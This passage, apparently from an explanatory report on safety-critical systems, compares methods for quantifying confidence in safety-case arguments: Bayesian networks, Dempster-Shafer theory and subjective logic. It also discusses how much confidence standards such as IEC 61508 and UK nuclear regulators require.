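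Both rules give low results for long arguments. With 100 subclaims at 99% each, the product is 37% and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby used these rules in earlier work but no longer recommend them in general, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument is built. They still use the product for subclaims that build on one another, such as detecting a fault, then diagnosing it, then repairing it. Each number is the confidence in one stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

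A low result doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. If a case depends on 100 independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, then at least one of them is probably false, but this matters only if it would make the system unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore start from all the ways the parent claim could be false, weighted by probability, and ask how much of that total each subclaim rules out. The right rule depends on how far the subclaims rule out the same ways.

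### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Engineers often support a claim in two different ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but might do harm if a fault activated them. Testing gives 95% confidence in this. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts:

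$$0.05\times 0.10 = 0.005$$

Confidence in the parent claim rises to 99.5%. But this calculation assumes independence, so independence is added as a sideclaim. If the assessor is 90% confident in that sideclaim, her confidence in the parent claim falls to 0.90 × 0.995, or about 89.5%.

That is less than the 95% that testing gave alone, even though the static analysis found nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to mean that a second line of evidence adds little when its independence is doubtful. The multiplication is harsher than that, because it counts the claim as having no support at all if the methods are not independent. In the worst case, the static analysis only repeats what the tests showed, and the tests still give 95%. Using that figure for the 10% chance that the methods are not independent gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

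Multiplying doubts can also give too much confidence, even when the methods are independent, because it counts the assessor's starting belief twice. Suppose she was 80% confident in the claim before she saw either result. Both the 95% and the 90% include that belief. Bayes' theorem, which counts it once, gives 97.7% instead of 99.5%. If she had started at 50%, the theorem would have given 99.4%.

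Dependence between subclaims matters most when confidence in each is low. With two subclaims at 49% each, multiplying the doubts leaves about 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. The true confidence could be as low as 49%, if both subclaims rule out exactly the same problems, or as high as 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones.

### Separate hazards

For subclaims about separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted sum. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. The assessor has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the corresponding subclaims:

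$$0.60\times 0.90 + 0.30\times 0.95 + 0.10\times 0.80 = 0.905$$

She is also 99% confident in the sideclaim that these three groups cover everything and do not overlap. Multiplying by 0.99 lowers the total to 89.6%.

If exactly one of the three situations will arise and nobody knows which, the weighted sum correctly gives the probability that the system will cope. But a safety case like the pump's claims that the risk from *every* hazard is acceptably low, so all the subclaims have to be true. With the same three numbers, the probability that they are all true is 68% if the subclaims are independent, and at most 80% however they are related. Anyone who reports 90.5% should explain which of these two probabilities it is meant to be.

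The choice of rule can matter more than the numbers that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
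| Each builds on the one before (90%, then 89%, then 95%) | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76% |
| They cover separate parts of the risk (50%, 20% and 30%) | Weighted sum | 86% |
| They all rule out the same problems | Take the highest | 90% |
| They are independent lines of evidence for one claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

### Evidence with a shared weakness

Engineers call an argument "multi-legged" when it has two or more lines of support for the same claim. A British defence standard once suggested using one leg of mathematical proof and one of statistical testing. Engineers hope that a mistake in one leg will not affect the other, just as a fault in a main shutdown system should not affect its backup.

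Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a two-legged argument that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³. One leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, and the other is testing. The tests need an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. Any mistakes in the specification are likely to be in the oracle too, so both legs can succeed when the system is dangerous.

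They represented these connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. Each quantity also has a table of probabilities. When somebody observes one quantity, such as a clean test result, Bayes' theorem gives updated probabilities for the others.

A small invented network shows why the connections matter. Suppose the pump's specification has a 95% chance of being right. If it is right, the software has a 90% chance of being safe, and the tests and the proof each have an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw. Safe software always passes both checks. If the specification is wrong, the software is unsafe but still passes both, because they compare it with the wrong specification.

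After clean tests alone, confidence that the software is safe is 93.5%. A successful proof alone gives the same figure. After both, it is

$$\frac{0.855}{0.855+0.00095+0.05}\approx 0.944$$

Here 0.855 is the probability that the software is safe, 0.00095 that both checks miss an ordinary flaw, and 0.05 that the specification is wrong. The proof has raised confidence by less than one percentage point, whereas multiplying the doubts would have put confidence at 99.6%. To become much more confident, the engineers would have to check the specification.

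Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second leg to an argument can increase confidence considerably. In one reasonably plausible example, it cut the doubt remaining after the first leg by two-thirds. But they also found that a second leg can reduce confidence even when its results are entirely favourable.

Confidence can fall even when every test passes. Suppose a successful proof leaves engineers 95% confident that a shutdown function fails only once in 10,000 demands. The other 5% is the chance that the specification is wrong, in which case the function is dangerous and the test oracle cannot detect its failures. The engineers then run 3,000 test demands and see no failures. A good function would pass them all 74% of the time, while a dangerous one would always appear to, so confidence falls to 93%. After 30,000 demands with no observed failures, it falls to 49%. A good function would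 probably have failed at least once by then, so it is now more likely that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. Engineers can guard against it by planting known errors in the software to see whether the oracle catches them.

Bayesian networks handle dependence better than the simple rules, but somebody has to find the dependencies first. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no tool can derive them from a safety case, because the case doesn't record them. They recommend a network only where subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. They admit that the probabilities in their own example were "plucked from the air", and they value such a model mainly for "what if" questions. Their example drew attention to the test oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct.

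### Disbelief and ignorance

A confidence of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing an assessor's opinion into three parts that add up to one: belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted part that represents ignorance.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, worked through an example in which two pieces of evidence support a claim that a hazard's probability is below one in a million:

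| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

Dempster's rule combines the two opinions by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. Belief multiplied by either belief or an uncommitted part counts as belief, and these products total 0.66. Belief and disbelief contradict each other, so the rule discards their products, which total 0.19, and divides everything else by the remaining 0.81. The combined belief is therefore 0.66/0.81, or 0.815. The combined disbelief is only 0.111, so the claim's probability could plausibly be as high as 0.889.

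Discarding contradictions can hide disagreement between assessors. If one assessor gives a claim 0.9 belief and 0.1 disbelief, and another gives the reverse, the rule discards 82% of the total and returns 0.5 belief and 0.5 disbelief, with nothing uncommitted. The rule also assumes that sources are independent. Ten such sources, each no better than the testing in the table, would together give 99% belief. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) warn in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* that the theory's rules may produce unrealistic values when an assessor combines many beliefs.

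Subjective logic uses the same three parts and adds a base rate, which is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. It also has a formula for turning observations into an opinion. With r observations for a claim and s against it,

$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\quad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\quad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Eight observations in favour and none against give 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty. To get a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of one half, the probability is 50% when there are no observations, and also when there are 49 for and 49 against. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1, and engineers should collect evidence. With 49 on each side, it is 0.02, so more evidence of the same kind will probably not settle the matter, and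 engineers may have to change the system or the claim.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend subjective logic to a whole safety case in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and a fixed operation to each link, so assessors can calculate confidence one part of the argument at a time. Each link also needs two opinions about the claim, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false.

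In one example, an assessor has 0.9 belief in a piece of evidence and 0.1 uncertainty. If the evidence holds, she would have 0.95 belief in the claim and 0.05 uncertainty. If it doesn't, she would consider the claim false. The calculation gives the claim 0.86 belief and 0.14 uncertainty, so her doubts about the evidence and about the step from evidence to claim both count as ignorance rather than disbelief.

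The full example has three pieces of evidence and two layers of subclaims. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because each step adds some uncertainty. One subclaim has no evidence, so its opinion is entirely uncertain. When Herd and colleagues fuse it with the opinion from another line of support for the same claim, that other opinion stays unchanged. Averaging the two would have lowered the result by treating missing evidence as bad evidence.

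A claim that depends on an assumption stays conditional ("if the assumption holds") until the assessor chooses to include her doubt about the assumption. She then marks the assumption as used, so that nobody subtracts the same doubt again higher up in the argument.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of the operations assume independent evidence, which fails when, for example, several measurements come from one dataset. Large arguments also need many opinions about links, which the method doesn't supply. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same logic to updating confidence while a system is in use.

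Bloomfield and Rushby think these theories suit the evaluation of evidence better than the argument above it. In their framework, reviewers have to resolve every defeater before anyone calculates confidence, so the finished case should contain no disbelief. It will still contain ignorance, though, and a single probability cannot show how much.

### Twelve techniques put to the test

Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, the researchers first tried to reproduce the worked example, then changed it in a way that should have had an obvious effect. They kept the original weights and rules to avoid the objection that they had misused the technique.

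They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. This doesn't show that the other three are reliable, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third's example did not lend itself to variations.

Six techniques let strong evidence hide weak or contrary evidence. In one case, engineers argued that they had dealt with 21 hazards. When the evidence on one hazard strongly contradicted this, with 0.05 belief and 0.90 disbelief, belief in the overall claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. For a system with four safety requirements, another technique placed 99% of belief in the "very high confidence" category when all four had strong evidence, and still placed 97% there when there was very low confidence that the system met one of them.

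Three techniques gave different answers depending on how engineers divided up the hazards. One, which rates claims from −2 to 2, gave the safety claim 1.85 when nine hazards were well controlled and the responsible engineer thought the tenth probably was not. When Graydon and Holloway described the nine as a single hazard, the score fell to 1.25, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

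They reported a larger fall in the example with 21 hazards, from 0.765 to 0.079, after merging 19 of them into one. The 0.079 appears to be a mistake, because it results from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The technique's formula gives about 0.56. The way engineers divide up hazards still matters, but much less than the published figure suggests.

Graydon and Holloway took a technique based on Bayesian networks and reduced the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The fault was in one of the network's tables, which the technique's inventors had called "very arbitrary". It made the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even when the list was incomplete.

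Another technique included the question of whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. The answer would be yes even if that information showed they were incompetent.

Graydon and Holloway criticized how people had applied probability theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, not the theories themselves. They also found that few of the papers explained how to use the result. Without that explanation, an assessor who calculates 80% confidence doesn't know whether that is plenty, barely enough or far too little.

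### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument logically sound. A reviewer who had 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the sideclaim that the list was complete, and the assessment would stop. A very weak claim among twenty strong ones would also stop the assessment.

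Their arithmetic also handles the hazard list better. They multiply confidence in the subclaims, which is 90% in this example, by confidence in the list. The result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. At 0.1% it would be 0.09%. (Their reply gives the lowest value as 0.01%, but Graydon and Holloway used 0.1%.)

Checking the logic first removes the extreme cases only because a person looks at each claim and rejects the bad ones, so the protection depends on how much confidence that person requires. Suppose 19 hazard claims have 99% confidence and the twentieth has 80%. A reviewer might accept the twentieth as true, and with equal weights the overall confidence would be 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that numbers help assessors find such claims, since a purely logical check can't show that one claim accepted as true is less certain than another. That is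 a good reason to record confidence in every claim, but it does little to justify trusting the total.

The total also leaves out the chance that the reviewers misjudged the logic. If one in fifty arguments that pass their check has a serious flaw, a calculated confidence of 99.5% is too high. For the same reason, a tiny risk estimate is too low when the argument behind it might be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which dividing up a claim raises the average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if engineers replace the first with ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived. If someone split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would give less confidence than the whole, so the average would not jump.

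That works for a test campaign but not for ten hazards that each have their own strong evidence. A weighted sum works better for the hazards. The average jumped because equal weights made the ten parts count for ten times as much as the original subclaim. If the parts share its 50% weight, at 5% each, the result stays at 72.5%. The assessor then needs to know how much each hazard contributes to the total risk, which may be hard to estimate before the assessment is finished.

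Nešić and colleagues propose a different fix. They trace some of the implausible results to networks that require the probability of a conclusion when one of its premises is false, which few experts can estimate. Their method calculates only a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion, counting the cases where every premise is true and adding nothing for the rest. A conclusion with a false premise therefore never gets high confidence. Adding premises can only lower the limit, so large arguments may have the same problem as under the product rule.

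### How long it takes

In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how much work three methods would take for a safety case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. The first was a Bayesian network method in which the assessor gives each premise a weight and adds an allowance for anything the premises leave out, to avoid filling in a full table of probabilities for each step. The second used Dempster-Shafer theory. The third was their own language, Certus, in which assessors can use named levels of belief from "reject" to "certain".

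| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 34 |

They modelled the case as a regular tree, based on the average size of six published cases, and assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. In the average case, they assumed that one step in five needs full attention and that software supplies sensible defaults for the others. They chose the timings by intuition rather than measurement, and describe the results as rough illustrations.

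The five-minute assumption largely determines the results. At five minutes each, the model's 132 pieces of evidence take up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Dempster-Shafer takes about twice as long, mainly because each piece of evidence is assumed to need two five-minute judgements, one for the verdict and one for the confidence in it. If an assessor could make both in the same five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15. Certus's small lead over the Bayesian network method is therefore not strong evidence that it is quicker, and the inventors of Certus carried out the comparison.

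Five minutes is also probably too short for difficult evidence. The twelve experts in the nuclear case study took four rounds to judge a single safety function. If each piece of evidence took an hour, the Certus estimate would be about 134 hours. That may be practical for a reactor, but developers who update software every few weeks would struggle to repeat it each time.

### Checking the numbers against outcomes

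No published study appears to have checked whether claims given 95% confidence by any of these methods turn out to be true about 95% of the time. Graydon and Holloway found that most of the twelve proposals offered only an illustrative example with a plausible result, though two offered more.

Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to judge arguments and compared their answers with the results of a Dempster-Shafer technique. The results typically differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 points on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same argument twice, their answers differed by almost as much, so the technique reproduced their judgement about as well as could be expected. But Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters, and agreement between the technique and the students doesn't show that either was right.

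The other study surveyed 21 safety experts about a technique for assessing evidence. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral. The experts had seen a presentation about the technique but no data on its accuracy.

Later work has not filled the gap. Nešić and colleagues tested their method on the cases where earlier techniques had failed and got the values they expected, which shows that it avoids known mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method with derivations and counterexamples, and Herd and colleagues illustrate theirs on one small argument.

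Grades have the same problem as numbers, because somebody still has to decide how to combine them. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon describes a scheme with four levels of assurance in which two different kinds of level 3 support justify a level 4 claim. The scheme's inventor offered no evidence that this rule was correct. Graydon compared five ways of expressing confidence, including integrity levels, Bayesian networks and Baconian probability, and found none ideal for every use.

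Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any method of calculating confidence. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Finally, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test is the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

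Researchers could start by checking claims lower down in the argument, which fail more often and more visibly than whole systems. For example, an assessor might record 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a more thorough analysis could later show whether the claim was true. A few hundred such records would show whether the starting numbers are trustworthy, but not whether the rules combine them correctly.

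## How much confidence is enough?

An assessor who is 95% confident in a claim still has to decide whether that is enough. Few safety standards directly specify how much confidence is required. Most instead sort safety functions into integrity levels, where a stricter level requires a lower failure rate, more demanding methods, or both.

### What an integrity level means

The most general of these standards is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that acts on demand, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. For a function that works continuously, the levels are defined by failures per hour, with SIL 1 at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and SIL 4 at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. Aircraft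 software and cars have lettered levels, and the strictest is A for aircraft software and D for cars.

| Standard | Levels, from least to most strict | What determines the level | Failure rate attached to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | How much the function has to reduce risk | Yes, at every level |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | E to A | How badly a software failure could affect the aircraft | None |
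| ISO 26262 (cars) | A to D | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and how well the driver could control it | Only for random hardware failures, at the stricter levels |

A DO-178C level is only a grade of rigour. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. A SIL is both a reliability target and a grade of rigour, and software developed with the required rigour may still miss the target. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508 gives a safety function a reliability target but doesn't require engineers to show that its software meets the target. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated the software's reliability adequately to an assessor, though they thought it should be routine.

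People also use SILs to express confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that people seem to expect more confidence in a SIL 4 claim than in a SIL 1 claim. "This controller is SIL 3" can therefore mean that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, that its makers used SIL 3 methods, or that someone is highly confident in it.

### Why following a process does not establish a rate

Suppose two teams follow the same SIL 3 methods perfectly, and these methods leave one fault in every 10,000 lines of code. A team that writes 1,000 lines will probably have no faults, while a team that writes a million will have about 100, yet both programs would be rated SIL 3. The failure rate also depends on how often the system meets the conditions that trigger the faults. Bloomfield and colleagues name program size as one influence that IEC 61508 ignores, and say that nobody has validated judgements of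 failure rate based on compliance with the standard.

A British study group examined the problem after the licensing of Sizewell B. Its report, *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, 1997), includes data on off-the-shelf software from the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries. Most of the systems fell short of SIL 2, and many fell short of SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because many of the failures were harmless and users probably didn't report others. But it suggests that the methods for SIL 3 or 4 would have to improve on ordinary practice by a factor of 100 or more, and the group doubted that this was possible without special measures.

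The group found that the American aircraft industry first justified its 10⁻⁹ target by good engineering and process, and only later calculated a rate from the record of a large fleet. In the published version of the report, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) concluded that conforming to the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for purpose. SCSC recommends a separate argument for conformance, which makes no direct claim that the risk is low enough.

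### The confidence figures in IEC 61508

The confidence levels in IEC 61508 apply to particular kinds of data. Bloomfield and colleagues listed those in the first edition, and later sources describe some of those in the second edition, published in 2010.

| Confidence | What it applies to | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Failure rates for hardware, and records of past operation | First |
| 95% and 99.9% | Examples of low and high effectiveness for a technique | First |
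| 95% and 99% | Past operation without failure, used to justify existing software | First and second |
| 90% | Field data on hardware, under an option called Route 2H | Second |

The 90% figure comes from *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H*, a guide by the certification company exida. None of these figures is a general rule for how confident an assessor must be that a whole function belongs in its level. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that 70% would be a weak rule for this, because in their SIL 2 example 70% confidence leaves the average only just inside the band.

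The second edition was still the published one in late 2026. The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected release. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the protection against design errors its developers have achieved, which is graded as "systematic capability". IEC has also revised the annex containing the 95% and 99% figures.

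The evidence required depends heavily on the confidence level. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* calculates that a product must run for 46 million hours without failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 99% confidence, or 30 million hours at 95%. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which takes 12 million hours. Analog Devices found little justification for the car industry's figures in the standard.

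IEC 61508 also builds in a margin that isn't reflected in the percentages. Its table for SIL 2 uses a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the strict end of the band, although a SIL 2 function may fail up to ten times as often. This is possibly because a component is only part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

### As low, and as confident, as reasonably practicable

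In Britain, an employer may have to reduce risk further even after reaching a target. Thomas (2017) explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect people's health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators express this duty as the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to pay for a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it would prevent.

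In *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, tells its inspectors how to apply the principle to safety cases. According to Ladkin (2008), HSE also uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets the principle.

The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations distinguished the work needed to achieve a given reliability from the work needed to demonstrate it. ALARP governed only the work needed to achieve it, and the operator and the regulator could negotiate how much demonstration was enough. The committee wanted official guidance to include the level of confidence in its definition of an "adequate" safety case.

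Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom took part in that study, call the missing principle ACARP, which means that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a claim is true. The nuclear industry had not adopted it by 2007. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for nuclear inspectors, comes close by expecting operators to justify their confidence in a system and explain why doing more would not be reasonably practicable. For example, an operator that cannot get a program's source code has to show that it made reasonable efforts and that no practicable alternative exists.

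Bloomfield and colleagues treat ACARP as part of ALARP because, they argue, more confidence lowers the expected failure rate. That is true only if the evidence turns out to be favourable, which nobody can count on beforehand. A better reason for ACARP is that evidence helps people make the right decision, including fixing a system that turns out to be bad.

### Claiming one level lower

Assessors often deal with doubt by accepting a weaker claim. If the evidence suggests SIL 2 but leaves substantial uncertainty, they treat the function as SIL 1. Calculations by Bloomfield and colleagues support this practice. Suppose an assessor's most likely value is 0.0003, in the middle of the SIL 3 band, and the developer claims only SIL 2. In the same bell-curve model, the average stays within SIL 2 even if the assessor is only 23% confident that the function belongs in SIL 3 or better. If the argument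 rests mainly on compliance with a process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing the claim by at least two levels.

Sizewell B's claim, for example, was cut from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, partly because of doubts about how the developers of the primary system's software had worked. ONR puts the requirement for the primary and secondary systems together at 10⁻⁷, typically 10⁻³ from the primary and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. However, a minister told Parliament that the primary would protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard (1989)). For the rarest faults, the plant relied on the primary system and on the faults being rare.

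Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If a shared cause disabled both once in a million demands, the combined figure would be about eleven times too low. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an informal remedy in which each system's failure probability is estimated conservatively before the two are combined. ONR regards it as an open question whether two complex computer systems fail independently, so where the requirement is stricter than 10⁻⁴ it currently expects one of them to be simple hardware, as at Sizewell.

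The argument continued after the reduction. The safety case assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met 10⁻³. Others wanted statistical tests to increase confidence in that figure, rather than to support a better one. The study group could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. Engineers ran such tests only after the plant had its licence.

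ONR has since made discounting a routine part of assessment. Its guide links the methods that engineers use to the failure probability they can claim:

| Methods used | Band in IEC 61508 | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim with a stronger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

Engineers who use the methods for a given SIL can initially claim only the weakest figure in its band. To claim 10⁻² for a SIL 1 system, they might use every SIL 1 method and some from SIL 2. ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best figure that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system.

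Discounting can mislead engineers who use the figures to find a plant's weakest point. Suppose the best estimates are 10⁻⁴ for the software and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for a valve. If the engineers raise only the software's figure to 10⁻³, the software looks twice as dangerous as the valve, and they may spend money on the wrong one. According to research published by ONR, software failures can artificially dominate a plant's risk model in this way.

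### Buying evidence or buying safeguards

Jelen and Williams, who defined assurance as confidence that a risk measurement is accurate, used the definition to decide how to spend money. An owner can buy evidence, which narrows the range of uncertainty around a risk estimate, or a safeguard, which lowers the risk itself. In one of their six cases, the whole range is above the acceptable limit, so the owner knows that the risk is too high and only a safeguard will help. In another, the range straddles the limit, and evidence may be worth more because it could show that the owner doesn't need the safeguard.

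Suppose a shutdown function must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Its engineers think there is an 80% chance that it fails once in 10,000 demands and a 20% chance that it fails once in 100. The average is about once in 500, twice the limit. They can spend $1 million on 3,000 realistic test demands or $10 million on an independent backup that works nine times out of ten (both costs are invented). With the backup, the system would meet the limit even if the function fails once in 100 demands.

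The tests would almost certainly settle the question, because the worse function would fail about 30 times and the better one seldom more than once. If the engineers test first, there is a 20% chance that they will have to buy the backup as well. The average cost in millions of dollars is

$$1 + 0.2\times 10 = 3$$

Buying the backup straight away would cost 10 million. The best choice depends on how likely the engineers think the worse value is:

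| Chance that the failure probability is 10⁻² | Cheapest way to meet the limit |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Buy nothing, because the average already meets it |
| Between about 9% and 90% | Test first |
| Above 90% | Buy the backup |

This comparison counts only the cost of meeting the limit, and ALARP can change the answer. Suppose one demand arises each year and an accident would cost 5 billion dollars. Even for the better function, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars a year, and the backup would reduce it to 50,000. Over 30 years, ignoring interest, that saves 13.5 million dollars, more than the backup costs. The operator should then install the backup whatever the tests show. Because evidence is worth buying only if some possible result would change the decision, the tests have no value here.

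### Should regulators set a number?

ONR already uses numerical confidence levels for some purposes. The failure probabilities in its guide are conservative estimates, meaning 95% to 99% confidence, unless it states otherwise. Models of a whole plant's risk typically use best estimates, which ONR equates with 50% confidence. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but about 7,000 at 50%.

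With a published threshold, developers know what to aim for before they spend money, and a regulator finds it harder to relax the standard under pressure. A threshold might also have settled the dispute over testing at Sizewell B. Without one, cost can influence the outcome unnoticed. The study group observed that operators tend to adopt cheap safety measures with little debate, but are tempted to argue that expensive ones aren't reasonably practicable.

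The opposing view is that the right level of confidence depends too much on the case for a general rule. The University of York's *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, calls the required level a subjective judgement. It says that where standards don't help, people may have to judge case by case, according to the risk. The page's section for practical guidance contains only the words "To be determined".

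ONR's figures also have a limited role, because its guide bases the safety case for software mainly on design, analysis and checking, with statistical tests as support. Even 99% confidence from those tests accounts only for chance in the sampling, and the tests may still have been unrealistic or some failures missed.

A fixed percentage also ignores how high the failure probability could be if the claim is wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³. If it could be no higher than 10⁻² when that claim is wrong, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 0.0015, but if failure could be certain, the chance could be as high as about 0.05.

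It therefore makes more sense to set a limit on the risk with the doubt included, and to work out the necessary confidence for each system. This still gives people a number to check, but it requires a defensible worst case, which is often a matter of judgement. SCSC recommends that every assurance case state and justify how well the system must perform and how much confidence people need in that performance. A regulator could enforce that without imposing one percentage on every industry.

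### Who should bear the doubt?

When the available evidence leaves doubt about a system's safety, someone has to bear the consequences. The developer may have to pay for more evidence, accept a weaker claim or delay the system. If the regulator approves the system despite the doubt, the people near it bear a risk of injury.

British nuclear practice places the burden of proof mainly on the operator. At Sizewell B, the operator had to make the case for the primary software, and the inspectorate did not have to prove it dangerous. Under ONR's even stricter default, an operator without a robust justification should claim a failure probability no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system, which means treating it as if it failed on nearly one demand in three.

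This is a sensible default because the operator knows the system best, profits from it and can usually obtain evidence more cheaply than anyone else. But this default can keep a sound system out of use when it would have made people safer. The study group thought computers could improve nuclear safety, for example through better monitoring, but found that proving them dependable at the time of licensing was often difficult and expensive.

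Regulators are poorly placed to accept the doubt themselves, partly because they don't suffer the consequences of an accident. The group also warned that assessors may find it harder to resist pressure when an assessment relies on subjective judgement, and saw this as a reason for independent assessment. At Sizewell B, the purchaser's independent evaluation took about as much effort as the developer's own work.

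Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional safety integrity level (SIL) based on the initial uncertainty, then a higher one after a period of successful operation. They add that the risk analysis would have to allow for the greater risk during that period. Organisations can reduce this risk by first using a component where its failure cannot hurt anyone, as some do with off-the-shelf products.

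If people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether it is acceptable, as Habli argues, they should also have a say in how much doubt to accept. To do so, they need to know how much doubt lies behind a discounted figure such as the 10⁻³ at Sizewell B.

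## How do safety management systems keep confidence up to date?

A safety case describes a system as it was when the case was written. Afterwards, parts wear out, operators change how they work, and the surroundings change. Suppose a reactor's safety case assumes one demand a year on the shutdown function, but the plant ages and starts to produce four. Failures to shut down the reactor will then be four times as frequent, even though the function is no more likely to fail on each demand. Someone has to count the demands to discover that the safety case is now wrong.

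A safety management system makes this kind of checking somebody's job. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for such systems.

### Four components

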